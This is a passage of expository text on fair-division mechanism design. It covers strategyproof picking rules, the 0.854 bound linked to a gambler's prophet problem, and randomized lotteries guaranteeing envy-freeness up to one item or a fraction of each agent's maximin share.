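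Suppose agent 1 picks. The items it leaves are worth 1 on average to agent 2, and the items it takes are worth at most 1 each, except for its jackpots. The expected total per item is therefore at most 1.414. The optimum also gives agent 2 its own jackpots, including those on items that agent 1 values at 1 and might take, and comes to 1.657 per item, so the ratio is 0.854.

Exchanging items does no better. A deal that swaps one item for another yields at most about 1.33 per item here. Larger deals move whole bundles, so an agent often has to give up items it values to get others.

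As the number of items grows, a picking mechanism reaches the limit for any distribution of values. Agent 1 takes its favourite 29% of the items and agent 2 gets the rest. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this achieves about 91% of the optimum. Letting agent 1 take half would achieve 94% in that case, but the 29% share protects against less favourable distributions.

Halpern and colleagues trace the number 0.854 to a known gambling problem. A gambler sees the first of two random prizes and must keep or reject it before seeing the second. With a good rule, the gambler can expect at least 0.854 of the larger prize. An agent who picks first faces the same choice for each item, because the agent must take or leave the item without knowing its value to the other agent.

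An agent who gets only 29% of the items may envy the other. But for every distribution, letting agent 1 take one of two shares, 29% or just under half of the items, achieves a 0.854 approximation and is envy-free with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of items grows. The designer has to know the distribution to choose the right share.

This 0.854 is an average over random values, so it is not comparable with the guarantees in the table. The total can be much lower for particular values. Suppose agent 1 values 100 items almost equally and takes 29 of them, which are the only ones agent 2 wants. If each agent's values sum to 1, the total is about 0.29 out of a possible 1.71, or 17%. The mechanism is still strategyproof for all values.

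If honesty only has to be optimal on average over the other agents' random values, a mechanism by Halpern and colleagues comes arbitrarily close to the optimum and is envy-free with high probability.

### Fairness before and after the draw

Universally strategyproof lotteries can't avoid the fairness limits of the previous section, because the draw selects a deterministic mechanism to which those limits apply. Lotteries that are strategyproof only in expectation can avoid these limits.

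Bu and Tao give a simple randomized mechanism for two agents. It splits any number of items into two bundles so that the allocation is envy-free up to one item whichever agent gets which bundle, then assigns the bundles by a fair coin flip. Each agent gets each item with probability 1/2 whatever it reports, so lying cannot change its expected value, and neither agent envies the other before the flip.

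One way to find such a split is to pair each agent's first and second choices, its third and fourth, and so on, and then put the two items of every pair in different bundles. In the previous section's example, agent 1 ranks the four items d, b, c, a and agent 2 ranks them a, d, c, b. Agent 1's pairs are {d, b} and {c, a}, and agent 2's are {a, d} and {c, b}. The bundles {c, d} and {a, b} separate all four pairs. Whichever bundle an agent gets, it values its item from each pair at least as much as the other bundle's item from the next pair, so it can envy the other agent only because of the first pair. A split that separates both agents' pairs always exists, because the links between paired items never form a loop of odd length.

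A lottery that gives each item to each agent with probability 1/2 cannot guarantee both agents more than half of their maximin shares in every outcome. Suppose agent 1 values three items at 2, 1 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 1, 2 and 1. Each agent's maximin share is 2. Both agents get more than 1 only if each receives its favourite item, so a lottery that guarantees this must give each agent its favourite item with probability 1.

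Babaioff and colleagues therefore use different probabilities. If the agents have different favourites, each gets its own for certain, and each remaining item goes to each agent with probability 1/2. If they have the same favourite, every item goes to each agent with probability 1/2.

The same probabilities result from tossing a coin to decide which agent takes one item and which gets all the rest. That lottery is strategyproof, so these probabilities give agents no reason to lie. But the lottery can leave an agent with a single item out of a hundred. Babaioff and colleagues keep the probabilities but use a lottery between two fairer outcomes, each with probability 1/2.

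If the favourites differ, the mechanism splits the remaining items into two bundles whose values, for each agent, differ by at most one item's value. A coin decides who gets which. If the agents share a favourite, the mechanism asks each whether that item alone is worth at least two thirds of its maximin share:

- If both say yes, one bundle is the favourite and the other is everything else.
- If both say no, the mechanism splits all the items as it does the remaining ones when favourites differ.
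- If only agent 1 says yes, the mechanism goes through the items in agent 1's order, three at a time. From each three, it puts agent 2's favourite into the first bundle, until that bundle is worth two thirds of agent 2's maximin share. Everything else goes into the second bundle.

For example, let agent 1 value six items at 10, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and let agent 2 value them at 5, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3. Both maximin shares are 10, and only agent 1 says yes. The first item and then the fourth go into the first bundle, which is worth 12 to agent 1 and 9 to agent 2. The second bundle is worth 8 to agent 1 and 11 to agent 2. All four values exceed 6.67, so either result of the coin toss is acceptable.

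Whatever the result of the draw, each agent receives at least two thirds of its maximin share, the most that any such lottery can guarantee two agents. Each agent's expected value is at least half of its total value for the items. Reporting truthfully maximizes an agent's expected value, but an agent who knew the result of the draw in advance might want to misreport to change the bundles.

The two fairness lotteries guarantee only 1/2 of the optimal total value, no more than the coin toss for each item. When the agents want different items, giving each agent an even chance of each item is fair, but half the time an item goes to the agent who doesn't want it.

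Bu and Tao prove that equal probabilities can no longer ensure envy-freeness up to one item when there are three agents and four items. They give another strategyproof lottery under which envy disappears after adding one item to the envious agent's bundle and removing one from the other's. With n agents, their equal probabilities guarantee each agent 1/n of the maximin share. Babaioff and colleagues guarantee a larger fraction when there are four or more agents. With ten agents, their lottery guarantees 0.207 of the maximin share after every draw, compared with 0.1 under equal probabilities.
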